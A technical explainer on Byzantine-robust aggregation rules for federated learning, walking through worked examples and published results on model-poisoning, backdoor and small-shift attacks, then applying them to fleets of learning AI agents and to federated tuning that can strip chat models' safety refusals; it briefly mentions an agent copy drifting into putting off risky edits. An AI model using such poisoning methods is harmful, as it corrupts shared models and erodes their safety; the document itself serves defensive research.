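Krum ignores distant updates when it scores each one because a simpler rule, choosing the update closest to all the others, fails against two corrupted copies that work together. Suppose that five sound copies send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and two corrupted ones send −65 and −10. The average of all seven is −10. The average of a set of points always has the smallest total squared distance to them, so the simpler rule chooses −10. The −65 is too far from the others to be chosen, but it moves the average to the other corrupted copy's update. Under Krum with $f = 2$, each score uses three neighbours. The score of −10 is about 356, while 0.9, 1.0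 and 1.1 tie at 0.06, so Krum returns a sound update, which is 0.9 if the copies are numbered in the order listed.

The server could also look for the most tightly packed group of $n - f$ updates, but it would have to check every possible group. With 100 copies, 10 of them corrupted, there are about 17 trillion groups.

Krum uses only one update per round, so it discards most of what the sound copies learned. Multi-Krum averages several updates. In the 2017 version, the server runs Krum, sets the chosen update aside, and repeats this on the rest until it has $m$ updates to average. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which the server scores all the updates once and averages the $m$ with the lowest scores. Each score in this version also includes one more neighbour than in the 2017 definition. With $m = 4$, this version averages the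 four sound updates in the five-copy example and returns 1.05, the same as the mean without the corrupted copy.

All four rules would have given the same answers if the fifth copy had sent −20,000, while the mean would have been about −4,000. As defined, the rules also weight every copy equally, so a corrupted copy can no longer gain influence by holding, or claiming to hold, more data than the rest. The drawback is that a phone with ten examples counts as much as one with ten thousand.

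### What the guarantees require

No rule can withstand corruption in half the copies or more, because the server could not tell which copies were sound. The rules differ in how close they come to that limit and in what the operator has to know.

| Rule | Result in the five-copy example | What the operator must set | Limit on the number of corrupted copies $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3.16 | Nothing | None tolerated |
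| Median | 1.0 | Nothing | Fewer than half |
| Trimmed mean | 1.0 | $\beta$, at least the corrupted share | Fewer than half, and at most $\beta n$ |
| Krum (2017) | 1.0 | $f$ | $2f + 2 < n$ |
| Multi-Krum (2026) | 1.05 | $f$ and $m$ | $2f < n$ |

Krum leaves $f + 1$ other copies out of each copy's set of nearest neighbours. At most $f$ of those are corrupted, so at least one is sound. Every neighbour of a sound copy, even a corrupted one, is therefore no further away than some other sound copy, which keeps the sound copies' scores low. Krum can still choose a corrupted update, but only if it scores at least as well as every sound one. The condition $n > 2f + 2$ ensures that such an update has at least one sound neighbour, so it can't be far from the sound updates.

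How close is close enough depends on how much the sound updates vary. Blanchard and colleagues assume that every sound copy draws its data at random from the same source and sends a gradient, the direction and size of a single training step. They prove that Krum's result points, on average, in roughly the right direction if

$$\eta(n, f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert$$

where $g$ is the gradient that unlimited data would give, $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical distance between one copy's gradient and $g$, and $d$ is the number of weights. Their formula for the factor $\eta$ gives about 4.2 for five copies with one corrupted, and about 20.8 for 100 copies with ten corrupted. In the larger group, the typical error in a copy's gradient must therefore be less than 5% of the gradient's length. Using more data per step reduces the error, but the gradient itself shrinks as training nears its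 end. The theorem then promises only that training reaches a region where the gradient is small, and Blanchard and colleagues note that corrupted copies can exploit the noise there.

Yin and colleagues measured how much accuracy robustness costs. Suppose that each of $n$ copies holds $s$ examples from the same source, and that a share $\alpha$ of the copies is corrupted. They prove that for strongly convex problems, which have a single bowl-shaped minimum, no method can guarantee an error smaller than about

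$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{s n}}$$

The term $1/\sqrt{sn}$ is the ordinary error from limited data, and it shrinks as more copies join. The term $\alpha/\sqrt{s}$ is the damage from corrupted copies, and adding copies does not reduce it if the corrupted share stays the same. With 1,000 copies, 100 examples each and 5% corrupted, the data term is about 0.003 and the corruption term is 0.005, ignoring constants. With 10,000 copies, the data term falls to 0.001 but the corruption term remains at 0.005. The damage is proportional to the corrupted share, whereas under the mean a single copy could do unlimited harm.

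The trimmed mean achieves this best possible rate if $\beta$ is at least $\alpha$ but not much larger, and if extreme values are rare among sound gradients. The median has an extra error of about $1/s$, because the middle of a lopsided set of values differs from its average. This error matters little when each copy has at least as many examples as there are copies. But the median tolerates more extreme values and doesn't require the operator to guess how many copies are corrupted. For neural networks, which are not strongly convex, Yin and colleagues prove only that training reaches a point where the loss is nearly flat.

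They tested the median and trimmed mean on handwritten digits, dividing 60,000 images at random among 40 machines. Two of the machines had wrong labels, with every 0 marked as 9, every 1 as 8, and so on. These machines followed the training procedure and sent gradients of moderate size, much as a machine with an accidental labelling fault would. A simple classifier trained with the mean reached 76.8% accuracy, compared with 88.0% when no machine was corrupted. The median raised accuracy to 87.2% and the trimmed mean to 86.9%.

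That test met the theory's main assumption, since a random split gives every machine similar data. Real federated systems depart from the theory in two other ways. Their copies usually train for many steps before reporting instead of sending single gradients, and their models have far too many weights for the median theorem, whose condition can hold only if there are more sound copies than weights. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes the median and trimmed mean as simple and fast, but not optimal for models with many weights. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the error of the median and trimmed mean must grow with the square root of the number of weights unless sound gradients meet stricter conditions. The rules may still work outside these conditions,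 but only experiments can show that.

### What the 2026 analysis of Multi-Krum adds

Engineers have preferred Multi-Krum to Krum for years because it tends to do better in tests. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for the version that runs Krum repeatedly, but left open whether the cheaper version, which scores the updates only once, was safe. Bareilles and colleagues proved that it is, in a sense they define precisely. For any rule $F$, they take the worst case over all possible updates and all possible choices of $n - f$ sound copies $S$:

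$$\kappa^{*}(F) = \sup \frac{\lVert F(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}$$

The numerator is the squared distance between the rule's result and the average of the sound updates, $\bar{x}_S$, and the denominator is the variance of the sound updates. A rule is robust if this ratio has a finite upper bound, and a smaller bound is better. The mean has no such bound. In the five-copy example, Krum's result of 1.0 is 0.05 away from the sound average and the variance is 0.0125, so Krum's ratio is $0.05^2/0.0125 = 0.2$, while Multi-Krum's ratio is zero.

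Bareilles and colleagues show that when $f$ of $n$ copies are corrupted, every rule's worst case is at least $f/(n-2f)$. They also find upper and lower limits on the worst cases of Krum and Multi-Krum. For 100 copies with ten corrupted, Krum's worst case is between about 1.2 and 6.6, and Multi-Krum's is between 0.5 and 2.6 if it averages 90 updates. Both of Multi-Krum's limits are lower, but the ranges overlap, so this doesn't prove that it is the safer rule for groups of this size. When corrupted copies are rare, Multi-Krum's upper limit is lower than Krum's only if it averages more than about 17% of the updates.

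This kind of guarantee holds for any set of updates, even if the copies have different data. But it limits how far the result can be from the average of the sound updates only relative to how much those updates differ. If they differ greatly, a corrupted copy can cause a large error without breaking the guarantee.

### Four airlines and one saboteur

Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) tested these rules in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, on a task where a hidden failure could kill people. Airlines may want to train a shared model to predict engine failures without showing each other their sensor data. The researchers simulated four operators with 50 engines each, using a NASA data set of turbofan engines run until they fail. Two operators had engines with one type of fault, and the other two had engines with two types. The model, a small network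 with 30,018 weights, estimated how many flight cycles each engine had left and whether it would fail within 30 cycles.

The one corrupt operator replaced the last reading of a temperature sensor with an abnormally low value in 30% of its training examples and relabelled those engines as healthy. It then trained normally and did not enlarge its update. The attack success rate is the share of engines close to failure that the shared model classified as healthy when their data contained the abnormal reading. The table gives averages over five runs. It also includes results for six operators, for harder data covering six flight conditions, and for a separate attack in which two operators reversed their updates and multiplied them by ten. For that attack, the researchers measured the error in predicted remaining cycles instead of backdoor success.

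| Test | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Krum ($f = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor success, 1 of 4 corrupt | 94.9% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 6.4% |
| Backdoor success, 1 of 6 corrupt | 45.8% | 18.2% | 11.6% | 3.4% |
| Backdoor success, 1 of 4 corrupt, harder data | 99.9% | 92.6% | 92.6% | 16.1% |
| Prediction error in cycles, 2 of 4 corrupt | 84.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 24.0 |
| Prediction error in cycles, 2 of 6 corrupt | 84.0 | 84.0 | 37.3 | 20.6 |

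Under the mean, the backdoor barely changed the error on ordinary predictions, which was 16.9 cycles with the backdoor and 16.6 without it. Krum cut the backdoor's success rate to about a fifteenth of what it was under the mean, and to zero in two of the five runs.

The median and trimmed mean have identical results because they are the same rule when there are four operators. The median of four values is the average of the middle two. Mitra and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.25, so the trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values and also averages the middle two. Both rules therefore use two of the four values for each weight, and a corrupt operator that trains normally will often have sent one of those two. This probably explains why the backdoor still worked about half the time.

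Single numbers are enough to reproduce the rules' failure against two corrupt operators. Suppose four copies have honest updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the copies with 0.9 and 1.2 multiply theirs by −10, sending −9 and −12. The middle two values are then −9 and 1.0, which average −4.0. The mean is −4.7, only slightly worse. With six operators, the median did better because two corrupt values can no longer reach the middle if both lie at the same end. The trimmed mean still failed because it removed only one value from each end when two operators were corrupt, which breaks Yin and colleagues' requirement that $\beta$ be at least the corrupted share.

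### Why Krum's result at four participants is fragile

Krum's original condition, $n > 2f + 2$, fails for four copies with one corrupted because both sides equal 4. Mitra and colleagues acknowledge that at least five copies would be needed. With six operators and one corrupt, the condition on numbers holds, and the backdoor succeeded 3.4% of the time. The 2017 guarantee did not strictly apply there either, because the operators' data differed. The 2026 analysis covers four copies with one corrupted, but only for the version of Krum that counts one more neighbour, and its upper limit of about 8.7 times the variance is weak.

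With four copies and $f = 1$, Krum scores each update by its distance to only $n - f - 2 = 1$ nearest neighbour. The two updates closest to each other therefore always tie for the lowest score, and the tie-breaking rule decides which of them every operator receives.

This explains why Krum succeeded against two corrupt operators and how easily it could have failed. In the example with −9 and −12, the closest pair is 1.0 and 1.1, so Krum returns a sound update. The corrupt values are far apart because multiplying two slightly different numbers by ten also multiplies the gap between them. If both copies had sent −10, they would have been the closest pair and Krum would have returned −10. Krum succeeded in the study because the corrupt operators each multiplied their own update without agreeing on what to send. No theorem guarantees that it will return a sound update if they do coordinate.

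Krum also performed worse than the mean when there was no attack, with a prediction error of 18.7 cycles compared with 16.6. Operators who trained alone had an average error of 17.9. The difference between Krum and training alone is within the variation between runs, but Krum seems to have cancelled the benefit of cooperating, as expected of a rule that discards three of every four updates. Under each of three attacks by a single operator that aimed to lower accuracy, Krum's average error was 23.8 cycles. The error was about 19 in four of the five runs and about 41 in the fifth, because Krum had selected a sound operator whose model fitted the shared test data poorly.

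Mitra and colleagues then had each operator keep the model's final layers private and share only the earlier ones, which turn sensor readings into general features. This made ordinary predictions more accurate but gave little protection. The backdoor succeeded on 63% of tests for the sound operators and 62% for the corrupt one, and in one run it succeeded every time for all four operators. The corrupted association was in the shared layers, so it still reached the private ones. When the server used Krum on the shared layers, the backdoor's average success rate for sound operators fell to 2.8%, but their prediction error rose from 15.8 to 17.6 cycles.

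These results come from simulated engines and a very small model, and the researchers chose the best round of each run by its score on the test data. The backdoor was fixed in advance, and Mitra and colleagues say an attacker who adapts to Krum could defeat it. The study is good evidence that comparing whole updates can stop a crude backdoor that the median lets through, but it can't show that a group of four is safe.

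### The cost in computing

A server can compute a mean by adding each update to a running total and then deleting the update. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all need the full set of updates. For a model with a billion weights at four bytes each, 100 updates take up 400 gigabytes.

Krum also compares every pair of updates, so its computation grows with the square of the number of copies. Blanchard and colleagues give it as $O(n^2(d + \log n))$. The word predictor in the model replacement experiments had 10 million weights and 100 copies per round, so Krum would have to square and add about 50 billion differences across 4,950 pairs, while the mean needs about a billion additions. A data centre can handle this, but with 1,000 copies per round the number of pairs rises to nearly 500,000. The repeated version of Multi-Krum multiplies the work by the number of updates it selects, while the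 version that scores them once takes about as much computation as Krum.

### The conflict with secure aggregation

For phone keyboards, privacy is a bigger obstacle than the amount of computation, because secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates. The server can compute the mean from that sum, but it can't apply any of the robust rules. In the five-copy example the sum is −15.8. Five sound copies that each sent −3.16 would produce the same sum, so the server couldn't tell from it whether the right answer was 1.0 or −3.16.

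As a compromise, an operator could run secure aggregation within small groups and take the median of the groups' averages. Yin and colleagues describe an earlier method that groups machines this way for accuracy rather than privacy, and point out that it fails if every group contains one corrupted machine. Suppose the server divides 100 copies into 20 groups of five. Ten corrupted copies, one in each of ten groups, can spoil half the averages, so the median is safe against at most nine. Without groups, it could in principle withstand 49. Users also lose some privacy, since each update is hidden among five instead of 100. Larger groups would hide each update better, but fewer corrupted copies could then spoil half the averages.

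Krum creates another privacy problem, even if the server can compute the scores without seeing the updates. The new shared model is the old one plus a single copy's update, and the server sends it to every participant. Anyone who saved the previous round's weights can subtract them from the new ones and recover that copy's update exactly.

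## Small, persistent errors that robust rules let through

In the five-copy example, the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum all nearly cancelled a corrupted update of −20. Suppose the fifth copy sends 0.8 instead, while the sound copies still send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.05. The mean, median and trimmed mean of all five updates are 1.0. Krum returns 0.9, because 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 tie for the lowest score and the tie goes to the lowest-numbered copy, which sent 0.9. Multi-Krum with four updates has to break a tie between dropping 0.8, which gives 1.05, and dropping 1.2, which gives 0.95. From these numbers alone, a server can't tell whether the corrupted update is the 0.8 or the 1.2.

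Under the first three rules, the shared weight rises by 0.05 less than it should each round. If the sound updates keep averaging 1.05 and the fifth stays 0.25 below them, the weight is 1 point behind after 20 rounds. The gap eventually stops growing because the sound copies start each round from the shared weight and partly correct it. If each sound update covers, on average, a tenth of the remaining distance to the best value, training stalls with the weight 0.5 below that value. The four sound updates then average 0.05, and their total of 0.20 cancels the fifth update of −0.20. If each sound update covers only a hundredth of the distance, the lasting gap is 5. A small, steady error therefore does more damage when the sound copies correct the weight more slowly.

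A drifted copy can push the average this way without anyone intending it. If one copy in a synchronized fleet picked up Composer's habit of putting off risky edits, its updates might differ from the other copies' updates by no more than those differ from each other.

### Shifts within the normal spread

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that corrupted copies can do harm without changing any weight a great deal, which early defences had assumed was impossible. The researchers divided the training data at random among 51 copies, so all had similar data, and trained one small network on handwritten digits and another on the CIFAR-10 photographs. In the main test on photographs, 20% of the copies were corrupt and shifted every weight by one standard deviation of the copies' values for that weight. When values follow a bell curve, about a third of them lie further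 than that from the average, so the shifted values were not outliers. The attacker saw only the corrupt copies' data and used the same updates against every rule.

In a separate test, 24% of the copies used smaller shifts to plant a backdoor meant to make the model give a chosen label to photographs with a certain pattern in the corner. The table shows both results. The Bulyan defence combines Krum with a form of trimmed mean.

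| Rule | Accuracy lost to the steady shift | Success of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% |

The original accuracy was 59.6%, so it could not have fallen by 66 percentage points, and the losses must be shares of that figure. The model trained with Krum therefore ended at about 20% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes.

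The plain mean did best in both tests because it diluted the shift. When a fifth of the copies are off by one standard deviation, the mean is off by only a fifth of a standard deviation. Krum applies a single copy's update, so whenever it picked a corrupt one, every copy received the whole shift. Even with 5% of the copies corrupt, Krum's model lost 33% of its accuracy. Going back to the mean would still be unsafe, because one corrupt copy can overwrite it with a single large update. Baruch and colleagues also found stronger settings at which their digit backdoor worked every time under the mean.

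The researchers also measured the effect of a shift that averaging couldn't dilute, by applying it to every copy at once. A shift of half a standard deviation cut accuracy from 96.1% to 89.0% on the digits and from 59.6% to 28.4% on the photographs. They attribute the larger drop to the photographs being a harder task. Copies' updates vary more on a harder task, so a standard deviation is larger, and an update can do more harm while looking ordinary. If this pattern extends to large models, which learn much harder tasks, ordinary-looking updates could damage them considerably.

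These losses are probably larger than accidental drift would cause, because the corrupt copies all moved in the same direction, one chosen to cause harm. Copies that drift for unrelated reasons would tend to move in different directions, so much of their effect would cancel out.

### Why many weights leave room for error

A change too small to notice in any one weight can matter because a network has so many of them. If an update is off by one unit in each of $d$ weights, the length of the whole deviation is

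$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + \dots + 1^2} = \sqrt{d}$$

Krum compares updates only by the overall distance between them. If sound updates to the word predictor with 10 million weights typically differ from their average by one unit in every weight, each is about 3,162 units from the average (the square root of 10 million). Krum has to accept updates that far away, or it would reject the sound ones. A corrupt update can therefore move one weight more than 3,000 times as far as usual while matching the average in all the others. It can also spread the same distance across all the weights, as in the experiments with small shifts.

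El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault studied this room for error a year before those experiments, in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018). They argued that proving training converges, as had been done for Krum, is not enough, because the loss of a neural network has many low points where training can settle, and an attacker can steer training to a bad one. They also proved that the room for error left by the existing rules grows with the number of weights, $d$, at least in proportion to $\sqrt[p]{d}$, where $p$ depends on how the rule measures distance and is 2 for ordinary straight-line distance.

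El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed Bulyan as a remedy. *FedGraM* (2025), a later paper on defences, describes its two steps. The server first runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly until it has selected $n - 2f$ of the $n$ updates, where $f$ is the number of corrupt copies the method must withstand. Then, for each weight, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the $n - 4f$ values closest to that median. An update with one extreme weight might pass the first step, but the second would discard the extreme value. This reduces the room for error to at most the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of weights, so more weights now leave less room. In El Mhamdi and colleagues' tests, a model trained with Bulyan did as well as one trained using only sound updates.

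Bulyan did much worse against the small shifts of 2019 because no single weight was extreme. It also averages few values when many copies are corrupt. It needs at least $4f + 3$ copies to withstand $f$ corrupt ones, so a group of five can't use it, and a group of 51 can withstand at most 12, the number in the backdoor test. With 51 copies and $f = 12$, the first step keeps 27 updates, up to 12 of which may be corrupt. The second step averages only three values for each weight, so it dilutes a shift far less than a mean of all 51 would.

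### Errors that repeat every round

*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) relies partly on the idea that a shift too small to detect might also be too small to matter. In its defense, the server compresses each update, measures what the compression loses, and gives less weight to updates that respond unusually to compression. Shome and Eiers tested it with 25 copies, nine of them corrupt, on 18 combinations of data and attack, including the small-shift attack from 2019. The defense had the highest final accuracy in seven combinations and came within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the others. However, all the copies had similar data, and the argument that a small shift does little harm is less convincing when the shift continues for thousands of rounds.

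Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that repetition defeats every rule without memory. The mean, the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan all compute each round's result from that round's updates alone, so it makes no difference to them if the same copy is always a little low. For any such method, the theorem shows that there is a bowl-shaped training problem on which the expected loss stays above the best possible value by at least the order of

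$$\frac{\delta\,\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

Here $\delta$ is the share of corrupt copies, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the random noise in each sound update, and $\mu$ measures how steeply the sides of the bowl rise. The number of rounds does not appear in the formula, so longer training does not remove the error. A flatter bowl makes the error larger, just as the lasting gap in the five-copy example grew from 0.5 to 5 when the sound copies corrected the weight more slowly. The result assumes that the number of corrupt copies is at least about four times the logarithm of the number of rounds.

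A simple form of memory gets around this limit. Instead of its latest update, each copy sends a running average of its updates, called momentum:

$$m_{i,t} = (1-\gamma)\,g_{i,t} + \gamma\,m_{i,t-1}$$

where $g_{i,t}$ is what copy $i$ computed in round $t$, $m_{i,t}$ is what it sends, and $\gamma$ sets how much the past counts. With $\gamma = 0.96$, the average reaches back over roughly 25 rounds. Random noise in the sound updates largely cancels over that time, but a steady push remains.

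Suppose the differences between the four sound copies are only noise, and each copy sends a plain average of its last 25 updates. Averaging 25 values divides the typical noise by five, so the sound copies might send 1.02, 1.04, 1.06 and 1.08. The fifth copy still sends 0.8, which now lies far outside the group. The median and the trimmed mean both return 1.04, so their error falls from 0.05 to 0.01. Krum also returns 1.04. The plain mean stays at 1.0 because it weights all values equally, so momentum helps only when combined with a robust rule.

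Karimireddy and colleagues also proposed a rule of their own, centred clipping. It starts from the previous round's result, $v$, and limits how far each update can pull away from it:

$$v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - v)\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

where $x_i$ is what copy $i$ sends and $\tau$ is the limit. If the previous result was 1.0 and the limit is 0.2, a corrupt update of −20 counts as 0.8, and the new result is 1.0. Ordinary clipping at a length of 2 gave 0.44. The cost grows only in proportion to the number of copies, not with its square as for Krum.

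In tests on photographs with 25 copies, five of them corrupt, the small-shift attack from 2019 greatly reduced the accuracy of every rule without memory. Momentum generally improved all of them, and centred clipping with momentum came very close to the accuracy of training without an attacker. The proof covers centred clipping only when at most 10% of the copies are corrupt, half the share in these tests, and its error bound includes a factor of 4,000, which the researchers say they did not try to reduce.

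The theory also requires the same copies to be corrupt throughout. If corruption can move to different copies each round, every method has the lasting error, with or without memory. Most phones in a phone network also lack a recent history. If a server picks 1,000 of 10 million phones per round, each phone takes part about once in 10,000 rounds.

### Copies with unusual data

Momentum averages each copy's updates over many rounds, which cancels random differences between copies but not persistent ones. A copy that works for a law firm will keep sending different updates from one that works for a hospital, and the averaging makes that difference clearer. A few law-firm copies can therefore look just like corrupt copies that push the model in the same direction every round.

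Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, showed that robust rules can ignore many uncorrupted copies. If about half of an odd number of copies send +1 and the rest send −1, the mean is close to zero, but the median and Krum return either +1 or −1. Either result ignores about half the copies, although none is corrupt.

An experiment confirmed this with 20 sound copies learning to read handwritten digits, where some digits were far rarer than others. When every copy had a similar mixture of digits, all the rules scored between 97.7% and 98.8%. When the copies had different digits, the mean still scored 98.8% and centred clipping did as well, but Krum fell to 89.9% and the median to 80.4%. The models trained with Krum and the median had learned only the two or three most common digits. They scored so well only because the test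 images were similarly unbalanced, so an operator looking at overall accuracy would not notice the missing digits.

Shejwalkar and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy on photographs, using 1,000 uncorrupted copies that held different data. The mean and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6% accuracy and Multi-Krum 86.2%, while the median reached 84.2%, Bulyan 81.1% and Krum 46.9%. Rules that average many updates lost little accuracy, while Krum, which keeps only one, lost almost half.

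In a second experiment, Karimireddy and colleagues corrupted five of 25 copies and had each of them repeat the updates of the same sound copy. A sound copy had originally produced every update the server received, so an update's content could not reveal the corruption. When the copies held different data, accuracy was 92.7% under the mean, 64.3% under the median and 37.3% under Krum. The repetition had given one copy's data six times its proper influence. The same thing could happen without an attacker if several copies do nearly identical work for one large customer.

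Better rules can reduce this damage, but no rule can remove it. Suppose four copies send 0, the fifth sends 1, and one of the five is corrupt. If the fifth copy is the corrupt one, the right answer is 0. If it is a sound copy with unusual data, then one of the four zeros is corrupt, and the right answer is the average of 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is 0.25. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so a rule that gives the right answer in the first case must be wrong by 0.25 in the second.

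Bareilles and colleagues show that every rule's worst-case squared error is at least $f/(n-2f)$ times the variance of the sound updates. The squared error here is 0.0625 and the variance is 0.1875, so their ratio is one third, exactly the minimum. For 100 copies with ten corrupt, the minimum is one eighth, which means an error of about 35% of a standard deviation. Averaging for longer can shrink the part of the variance that comes from noise, but not the part that comes from differences in the copies' data.

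Karimireddy and colleagues likewise conclude that training may never reach the exact best model when copies hold different data. They prove exceptions for data that differ only mildly and for models large enough to fit every sound copy's data at once. In the second case, the sound copies no longer disagree once training reaches a model that fits all their data, because their updates all shrink to zero there. Very large models may come close to this condition on ordinary training data, but it can't hold if the copies' users want opposite behaviour in the same situation.

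The same paper proposes bucketing to reduce the differences. In each round, the server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies a robust rule to the averages. Averaging $s$ updates cuts the variance to roughly $1/s$, and an unusual copy is less likely to be ignored round after round. But one corrupt update spoils its whole group. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that groups of $s$ can therefore multiply the corrupt share by $s$, and that an unlucky shuffle may not reduce the differences at all. Its alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, replaces each update with the average of those closest to it, and had consistently smaller errors than bucketing in the paper's tests.

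### The case that real systems are safer

In the experiments with small shifts, 20 to 24% of the copies were corrupt. Shejwalkar and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, consider this unrealistic for phones. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so a quarter would be 250 million phones. At their estimate of $25 per device, buying that many would cost more than $6 billion. An attacker would also have to avoid detection and keep up with frequent changes to the software. Someone able to corrupt that many phones, such as an insider at the company that makes the app, could probably take over the server instead.

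They estimate that an attacker could realistically choose the weights sent by at most 0.01% of phones, or tamper with the training data on at most 0.1%. At these levels, the best attacks they tried, including the small-shift attack from 2019, lowered accuracy by no more than one percentage point under clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. With 1% of phones corrupted, the loss was still below one point in most settings. They also ran an attack for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of the copies corrupted, to test whether the damage would build up slowly. It had no effect under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and accuracy fell by less than 5% under clipping. They recommend simple defences such as clipping, because it takes far less computation than Multi-Krum and protected the model about as well in the main tests.

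Random selection explains much of this safety. If 0.01% of phones are corrupt and the server picks 50 per round, only about one round in 200 includes a corrupt phone. To have a lasting effect, corrupt copies must take part in nearly every round, as they did in the 2019 experiments. The two sets of results are compatible because small shifts defeat robust rules when a fifth of the copies send them constantly, but do almost nothing when one phone sends one occasionally.

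Shejwalkar and colleagues also claim that the plain mean is safe at realistic levels of corruption, but their evidence is weaker. Attackers who chose the weights of 0.01% of the copies lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9% on photographs and from 85.4% to 76.4% on shopping records. For handwriting, the paper reports a loss of ten points in one place and about two in another. It also scores each run by its highest accuracy in any round, so a model that did well early could still get a high score even if a corrupt update badly damaged it later.

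The paper argues that in systems of up to about 100 organizations, such as banks or hospitals, contracts and professional maintenance make it unlikely that any participant will send deliberately chosen weights. In its simulation of 50 organizations, doctored data had no effect even when the updates were simply averaged. But contracts do not prevent accidental faults or drift, which matter more in a group as small as the four airlines.

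### Applying the phone results to AI agents

Some of these assumptions would hold for a fleet of AI agents that learn on the job, and a few would hold better than they do for phones. If one company runs every copy on its own machines, an outsider would have to break into those machines to choose the weights a copy sends. The company would know which copy sent each update, so it could use momentum or keep records. It could also limit how much data any copy contributes, which Shejwalkar and colleagues found highly effective against doctored data. It could pick copies at random in each round, but if it wanted every copy's lessons in the shared model quickly, it would have a reason to include all of them, and then even a small corrupt share would be present in every round.

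The estimate that attackers can doctor the data on only 0.1% of devices is based on how hard it is to reach a phone. An agent's experience comes from its users and from the files and web pages it reads, so someone who wants to influence its training may need only an account or a website. The phone estimate is therefore a poor guide to how many agents hostile users could affect.

The least suitable assumption for agents is that corruption affects only a tiny share of the copies. The assumption is reasonable when an attacker has to take over devices one at a time, but not when many copies learn from the same flawed reward. If a server picks 100 copies per round and 0.01% of the fleet is corrupt, about 99% of rounds include no corrupt copy. If a flawed reward has biased 10% of the fleet, fewer than one round in 30,000 includes only unbiased copies. The second case is much closer to the conditions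 of the 2019 experiments, although the biased copies would not be choosing their updates to do the most harm.

The phone results also don't cover backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that mislabelled data can plant a backdoor despite the best defences, even though the same method doesn't affect overall accuracy in an undefended system. Goal drift is similar, because a model can become more willing to do something its developers forbid while answering ordinary questions as well as before. Even a fall in accuracy can be hard to notice. Shejwalkar and colleagues also point out that a company whose model scores 82% may never learn that it could have reached 85%, because it has no uncorrupted model for comparison.

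## Loss of safety training in jointly tuned chat models

A chat model can stop refusing harmful requests and still answer ordinary ones as well as before, so an operator who checks only ordinary answers may not notice. Developers turn a language model into a chat assistant through instruction tuning, which trains it on requests paired with good responses. Safety training adds harmful requests paired with refusals. In federated instruction tuning, several organizations tune one model together without sharing their conversations.

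The rounds work as in federated averaging, except that the copies and the server exchange only adapters, as *ProtegoFed* (2026) describes. In a typical setup for Llama 2 7B, the adapter holds 16.8 million numbers, 0.25% as many as the model's 6.7 billion weights. That is enough to change how the model responds to harmful requests.

### Averaging the two adapter matrices separately

Copy $i$ changes each weight matrix by $B_iA_i$, the product of its adapter's two thin matrices. The exact average of these changes over $N$ copies is

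$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} B_iA_i$$

Many systems instead average the two matrices separately and multiply the results:

$$\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} B_i\right)\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\right)$$

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FedRot-LoRA*, explain that the exact average of several adapters usually doesn't fit into two matrices of the original size. The average of ten rank-8 adapters can have rank 80, so sending it takes more data, and the copies can't simply resume training from it.

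The shortcut gives a different result because multiplying the averaged matrices produces terms such as $B_1A_2$, which combine matrices from two copies that never trained together. In an example from Zhang and colleagues where each matrix is a single number, one copy has 2 and 0.5 and another has 1.5 and 2/3. Each pair multiplies to 1, but the averages, 1.75 and 0.583, multiply to 1.02.

The error can be much larger. Suppose four of five copies hold 1 and 1, while the fifth holds −1 and −1. Every product is 1, so all five adapters have the same effect, and testing the fifth copy's behaviour would reveal no problem. But averaging each number separately gives 0.6 and 0.6, whose product is 0.36 instead of 1. Ordinary training from a shared starting point is unlikely to produce such a pair, but a bug or a Byzantine copy could. Using the median would avoid the error, because it is 1 for both numbers.

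In normal use the error is smaller because every copy starts the round from the same shared pair. If copy $i$ changes the two matrices by $b_i$ and $a_i$, and $\bar{b}$ and $\bar{a}$ are the average changes, the shortcut differs from the exact average by

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(b_i-\bar{b})(a_i-\bar{a})$$

This mismatch is zero if either matrix is the same in every copy, and it tends to grow as the copies diverge. Some methods therefore freeze one matrix and train only the other, which limits what the adapter can learn. Others average the full products and compress the result, which takes more computation. In Zhang and colleagues' method, each copy rotates its matrices towards the previous round's shared matrices before sending them. The rotation changes both matrices but not their product, so it reduces the mismatch without altering what the copy learned.

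### Three corrupted copies in ten

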